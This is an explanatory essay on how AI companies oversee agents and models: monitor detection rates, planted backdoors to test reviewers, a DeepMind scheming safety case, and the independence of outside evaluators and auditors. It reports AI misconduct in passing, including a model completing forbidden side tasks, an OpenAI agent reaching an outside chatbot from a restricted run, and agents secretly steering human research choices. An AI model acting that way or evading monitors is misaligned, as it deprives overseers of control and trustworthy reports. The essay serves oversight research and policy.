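STECA normally starts from an engineer's description of how a planned system will operate. AI companies don't publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the companies' safety frameworks and reports. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Four duties had no named owner in the public record: keeping access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risk and reporting on it every quarter, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a model. California law already requires the risk assessments and quarterly summaries.

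They also found that a named official could allow temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but nobody had the power to withdraw it. Separation of duties needs both powers, because if a checker discovers a problem after the model is in use, somebody must have the authority to act on it.

### How ordinary work weakens the checks

Monitors can fall behind the models they watch. A company may give staff a new model overnight, while the monitor's instructions and thresholds still suit the old one. In one test from Anthropic's April figures, Mythos Preview completed a forbidden side task in 69 runs. The monitor that Anthropic used early in the model's internal deployment, when staff were already using the model, flagged 70% of those runs. A later version, which reasoned in writing before deciding, flagged 93%. The figures do not isolate the cause of the difference.

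Carlucci and colleagues also worry that the explanation an agent attaches to its code primes reviewers who read it before the code. They argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones, because both come to the code with expectations from the explanation.

Tests written by agents can contain the same mistaken assumptions as the agents' code. Suppose an agent always assumes that a customer has only one account, and writes a program on that basis and a test that the program passes. A later agent reads both before starting its own task and copies the assumption. When an engineer writes code that handles two accounts correctly, the old test fails, and the correct code looks like the mistake. Each merged change adds to the material that agents and reviewers use to decide what is normal.

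The most worrying pattern is several safeguards weakening at once. One group of managers sets the agents' permissions, the monitors' thresholds and the rules for code review. Under pressure to work faster, they may grant a few exceptions, remove an alert that has never found anything, and leave review staffing unchanged while the number of changes doubles. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but each makes the company less likely to catch a problem. The safeguards may then fail on the same cases, even if they use different technology, because the same people weakened them all for the same reason.

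Carlucci and colleagues say they have not shown any of this happening. Public documents describe how companies intend to work, whereas FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. A duty with no publicly named owner may have one inside the company. The researchers did not rank the hazards, because that would require incident records and other data that companies keep private. Other analysts might draw the system differently. The researchers also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered.

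FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, so an agent deliberately avoiding its monitor would need a separate analysis. A company can best use the results as a list of things to check against its own records, such as the number and age of its permission exceptions and how many changes each reviewer now handles.

### Judging research that has no answer key

Reviewing research is harder than reviewing code, because a weak study can run without errors and still fail to answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues separated the researcher from the judge using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central question of a strong unpublished paper, so the agents could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper, and so had already worked on the problem, graded the result.

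Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each paper. They completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. A company that judged these projects by whether the code ran would have wrongly counted them as successes.

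Authors may prefer answers that resemble their own, so they are not neutral graders. The method still has an advantage over ordinary peer review, which Kirgis and colleagues consider overstretched and inconsistent. But two papers are a small sample, and each test requires people who have already done the research, so a company cannot check thousands of agent-led projects this way.

People can also lose control of a research decision that is formally theirs. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and the human participants chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues do not report how often people would have chosen it without the agents' influence, so the size of the effect is unclear. The trial is relevant to a recent Anthropic project they describe, in which agents designed every experiment and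 people contributed little beyond the general direction. If those people also rely on an agent to explain the results, their next decision about the direction depends on that agent too.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies list the decisions that only a person may make, such as approving a large training run or weakening the monitoring of agents. Companies would also report any case in which an agent made one of these decisions. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which.

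### Planting flaws to test the reviewers

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing review by planting flaws throughout the agents' activity, such as a code change with a backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has run tests of this kind on automated reviewers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

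Misses should be counted separately at each stage. If a company plants 250 flaws and the stages perform as in the earlier example, monitors will miss 25, filters will drop another 45, and reviewers will fail to recognise 18. The overall miss rate is 35%, plus or minus six percentage points, and more than half of the misses come from the filters. Giving reviewers more training would do little for this company, which should first change what reaches them.

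Two American precedents show that regulators can require such tests. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens that airport staff are watching, and measures how often they notice. Clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents somebody else already knows, alongside samples from patients, and face sanctions if they do not. Laboratory staff are not told the answer, but they may know that the sample is a test. The airport version is closer to what an AI company would need, because the test appears during ordinary work. It is also safe, because the weapon is only an image. A planted backdoor is real code, so the testers need a reliable way to remove it if everyone misses it.

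The main objection to testing review with planted flaws is that people work differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues agree and note that AI models do too, so the results probably make review look better than it is. A high miss rate would therefore be more informative than a low one. Spreading the tests out helps disguise them. If Anthropic planted 250 flaws over a year and most of them reached people, about one in 14 of the transcripts its researchers read would be a test.

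Because serious misconduct is rare, most of the alarming transcripts a reviewer sees might be planted, and the reviewer could dismiss a real one as another test. The company should make reviewers report every case and start to respond before anyone tells them whether it was a test. People outside the review team also need to choose the flaws and keep the list, so that the team isn't checking its own work, as Leeson did when he signed off his own reconciliations.

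Pistillo and colleagues would test decisions in the same way, by having agents submit flawed proposals and recording how often people overrule them. This is a sensible exercise, but it will not produce a reliable estimate of that rate, because a company may approve only a handful of large training runs in a year and senior managers would soon learn to expect planted proposals.

### Time from action to remedy

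Finding a problem is of limited use if the agent carries on. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies measure the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to an effective response. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot from a restricted training run. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person started looking three minutes later, but stopping the run took another 2.5 hours. A faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes, so OpenAI needed a quicker decision or a quicker way to carry it out.

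Carlucci and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their generic company. Its monitors review sessions after they end, so a warning may come after the code has been merged. The company can often undo a bad change, but it cannot recover information that an agent has sent outside.

Response times could also show when reviewers are overwhelmed. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff read 50 a week, a backlog that would take almost two years to clear. The example is somewhat misleading, because Anthropic already receives 20 times that many flags every week and its filters discard most of them, and staff could also work faster in an emergency. The danger is a surge of flags that the filters correctly pass on, because a person needs to review each one. A company facing such a surge may let agents stop jobs or withdraw access on their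 own. Pistillo and colleagues want the company to report those cases separately, since a fast response time would otherwise hide the fact that people were no longer reviewing the flags.

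## Evaluators from outside the company

The public would learn little from tests with planted flaws if each AI company ran its own and chose which results to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. These evaluators would have close to an employee's access, so they could see evidence that the companies keep private. Their independence will depend on who chooses them, who pays them and who controls what they publish.

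### Access, duties and the right to publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pledge in an essay on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would give outside evaluators similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as the company's first embedded evaluator.

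Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release. Evaluators embedded in a company could also watch a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and question employees. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to test its models and safeguards, verify that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. If a company promises that every new model will pass a safety test before staff may use it, an evaluator who receives only the finished model can repeat the test, but an embedded evaluator can also find out whether staff used the model before the test or whether managers lowered the passing score after seeing the first result.

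Evaluators' right to publish is much less clear. If they need the company's permission to publish, their work is useful mainly to the company, even if they can see everything. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators can give the public "a more informed account of benefits and risks", but acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what information evaluators should have or how they should report their findings.

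Working inside a company also makes evaluators more dependent on its staff. Evaluators who attend the company's meetings for months may adopt its assumptions, and they will often need an employee to explain what they are looking at. For a similar reason, IEEE 1012 rates technical independence as only conditional when checkers work side by side with developers. A second group could compensate for this dependence by reviewing the evidence without the explanations, though it would need the same access.

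### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture was already an important commercial partner of Anthropic. In 2025 the two companies agreed to form a group of 30,000 people who would train on Claude and help clients use it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. In March 2026 Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. It had also projected that its work with AI partners including Anthropic and OpenAI would more than double in the coming year. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that no customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code than Accenture.

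On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times quotes three minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings.

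Accenture is a separate public company, so it appears to meet the first condition, and an ordinary fee would meet the third, but it clearly fails the second. The main problem is Accenture's other business, which gives it more to lose. Anthropic's decision to fund the work directly is a lesser concern, because the letter's minimum conditions allow an AI company to pay for its own evaluation. If an evaluator earned $20 million a year from evaluations and $300 million from selling products built on the company's models, a harsh report with a 10% chance of ending the second relationship would have an expected cost of $30 million. That is more than the whole evaluation fee, even though the fee did not depend on the findings.

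Anthropic is paying because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but wrote that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also argued that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would be valuable. Another advantage of a large consulting firm is that it can survive without any one AI company. But that knowledge of business use comes partly from the work that creates the conflict, and Anthropic could have hired Accenture's staff as advisers without calling them independent evaluators.

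Anthropic and Accenture both expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That figure is not Accenture's fee. The agreement is non-exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as promising to announce other evaluators "in the coming weeks" and expecting Accenture to work with other developers. Having several evaluators would be an improvement if each could publish separately, because a company would find it harder to dismiss a finding that two of them had made.

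METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, was in talks to join parts of the programme using its own money. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence too, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It does accept access to their models, including free use. It could not do this kind of work if a company withdrew that access, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

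### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had meanwhile been examining Anthropic under a separate agreement. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research complain that this assessment, the broadest by an outside group so far, was published without most of its "decisive" evidence and lost one of its planned checks partway through.

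A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

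Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and state whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is better than an edited report that looks complete.

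Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the company's account in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

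This is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping them from everyone outside METR and Anthropic, especially since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR's published numbers depend heavily on judgement. Its main estimate from one index of test scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other methods of analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Without the redacted evidence, readers can't tell which part of that range to believe.

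However, Apollo's word "decisive" is a little too strong. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it, so a reader with full access might still have been uncertain.

The check that was dropped midway would have verified how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety. McCandlish's statement does not mention it. Losing this check matters more than its size suggests, because an auditor can test a company's account against computing records fairly directly, whereas an estimate of acceleration depends on many debatable assumptions. If the scope of an audit can shrink while it is under way, the auditor may lose the questions with the clearest answers.

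### What access allowed METR to find

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on AI speeding up AI research, reading both the public version and a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

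The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A public report that placed the company below 2 was therefore technically accurate but misleading. METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. People who had read only the public version could not have made this comparison.

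In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had gone further, writing in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

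In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that the same part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in February, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse and badly framed, and that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. An outsider can find this kind of flaw without being cleverer than the report's writers, because the outsider has no stake in the survey being good enough.

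The February report drew heavily on internal evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the public version. For a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and covered Anthropic's redactions in its review. METR's own redacted assessment in November would need a similar check by someone else, such as a government official or a second evaluator, who could read the full version and confirm that the public one gives a fair impression.

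After its first review of this kind, in 2025, METR warned that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. The reviewers saw what the company gave them and depended on it to answer truthfully. They could find errors in an honest argument much more easily than they could find records nobody had mentioned.

### Reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case with little access

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how much outsiders can do when working mainly from a published safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four months of full-time work in total. METR's team spent about six months of work assessing Anthropic, so the two projects differed more in access than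 in effort. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

DeepMind's safety case concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an adequate understanding of its own situation.
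2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the second with tests of the model, but the reviewers found a serious weakness in the first. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a mistaken software release led the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Both incidents required only privileged access to important systems and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

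Both examples were accidents rather than sabotage, and neither shows that Gemini could cause such an accident. The second is also weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss did not exceed the $1 billion threshold they had set for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike loss did exceed it, however, and one clear exception is enough to undermine the claim that severe harm always requires great stealth. This gap in the argument would remain even if DeepMind's tests were perfect.

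The reviewers also found other gaps in what the argument covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". It had not made clear whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by about 185,000 Google employees. The reviewers could not determine whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's release or had written it only as research. They also had no access to the hazard analysis that engineers in other safety-critical industries would normally prepare.

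Some of these gaps may only be omissions from the document, since DeepMind may have had a clear definition and a thorough hazard analysis that it did not publish. With limited access, the reviewers could not tell such omissions from faults in the company's reasoning. They recommended that developers give reviewers a description of the system and its surroundings, the decision the argument is meant to support, and the conditions under which the argument would stop being valid.

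The review team's procedure is a good model for other reviews. Each member first read the safety case alone and listed concerns, so nobody's first impression depended on a colleague's. Two members later examined separate branches of the argument and criticised each other's work. The team also listed its own ways a model could cause harm, instead of only checking those DeepMind had considered. Two reviewers formally weighed how strongly each piece of evidence supported each claim, but found the exercise instructive and its results not directly useful.

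### The Gujarat audit trial

None of these reviews shows what would happen if a company no longer chose or paid its examiner. The strongest experimental evidence comes from a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

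Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have an accredited outside auditor measure their pollution each year and report it to the state regulator. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under this system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They left 240 under the usual rules and made several changes for the other 233, starting with assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff measured pollution again at a random sample of the plants soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

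Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules in the same period also reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people. Plants under the new rules reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the usual rules, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. If pollution levels followed a normal distribution, a reduction of that size would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile.

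False reports fell much more than pollution did. An accurate reading reduces pollution only if it reaches a regulator that the plant expects to act on it.

### How far the result carries over to AI

| Arrangement | Who chose the examiner | Who paid | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual rules | The plant | The plant | The state regulator |
| Gujarat, trial rules | Random assignment | A central pool | The state regulator |
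| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled rules on reporting |
| METR's assessment | Anthropic invited METR | METR's donors, with free AI use from Anthropic | The public, after Anthropic's redactions |

Accenture's position resembles that of a Gujarat auditor under the usual rules, with the added complication of a large business partnership. The trial shows that this structure can corrupt an entire audit market, but Accenture will not necessarily report falsely. A prominent firm under close public attention may be more careful with its reputation than a small auditor whose reports few people read.

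A central pool of funding is the easiest part to transfer to AI. Companies could pay into it according to their size, and somebody else could decide how to spend the money. The number of companies hardly matters, and Anthropic itself favours pooled funding.

Random assignment is more difficult because only a few companies build the most advanced models and few organisations can evaluate them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to share among them. If three organisations are qualified to examine a company and two of them do other business with it, only one is eligible. Assignment by an outside body would still stop the company from picking the most lenient evaluator. Over time, funding training and setting common access rules would increase the number of eligible evaluators.

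Rechecking works best when a question has a measurable answer. A second team can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but two competent, honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive people. That team could at least check facts, such as how much computing power went to safety, whether a test ran before release, or how many planted flaws reached human reviewers. For disputed judgements, it could examine the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion.

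The trial also changed payment, assignment and rechecking together, and later the reward for accuracy, so its results don't separate the effect of each change. An AI company that adopted only central funding might not get the full 80% improvement. Researchers would also struggle to repeat the trial with AI companies, because there are too few of them to compare two groups.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

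Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A legal duty means developers can't choose whether to be examined, whereas Anthropic's arrangements leave that choice with the company. But audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, and most of the plants that exceeded the particle limit still passed. The Illinois audits will face the same risk to the extent that developers choose and pay their auditors.

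A public registry of auditors, such as California's, can identify who is entitled to do the work, and an authority that controls the registry can remove auditors who do it badly. The registry could also provide the pool of candidates for random assignment. By itself, though, it does not determine who chooses an auditor from the list or who pays. Accreditation did not stop Gujarat's auditors from pleasing their clients.

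Of the three, the White House accord constrains companies least. The leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It commits them to independent external auditors, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it cannot force a signatory to answer an auditor's questions. Tom's Guide adds that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

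| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that would protect independence | An outside body, from a list of qualified auditors | A pool that the audited company does not control | A regulator in full, and the public with justified redactions |

Few existing rules come close to the last column of that standard. California and New York require developers to publish safety documents, but the developers write them. Pistillo and colleagues note that companies that signed the European Union's code of practice have agreed to share their model reports with the EU's AI Office, so a public authority can at least read them. Pistillo and colleagues propose that American companies make confidential disclosures to the government, and that independent examiners or government assessors check them. This would answer much of McCandlish's objection, because a regulator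 can read the details of a speedup without revealing them to competitors.

A regulator that receives bad news in a confidential report may do nothing, and the public will not know that the regulator could have acted. An auditor should therefore keep the right that METR negotiated to tell the public when a company has removed evidence and whether the conclusions depended on it. The auditor should also be able to disclose when someone has narrowed the scope of the audit after it began.
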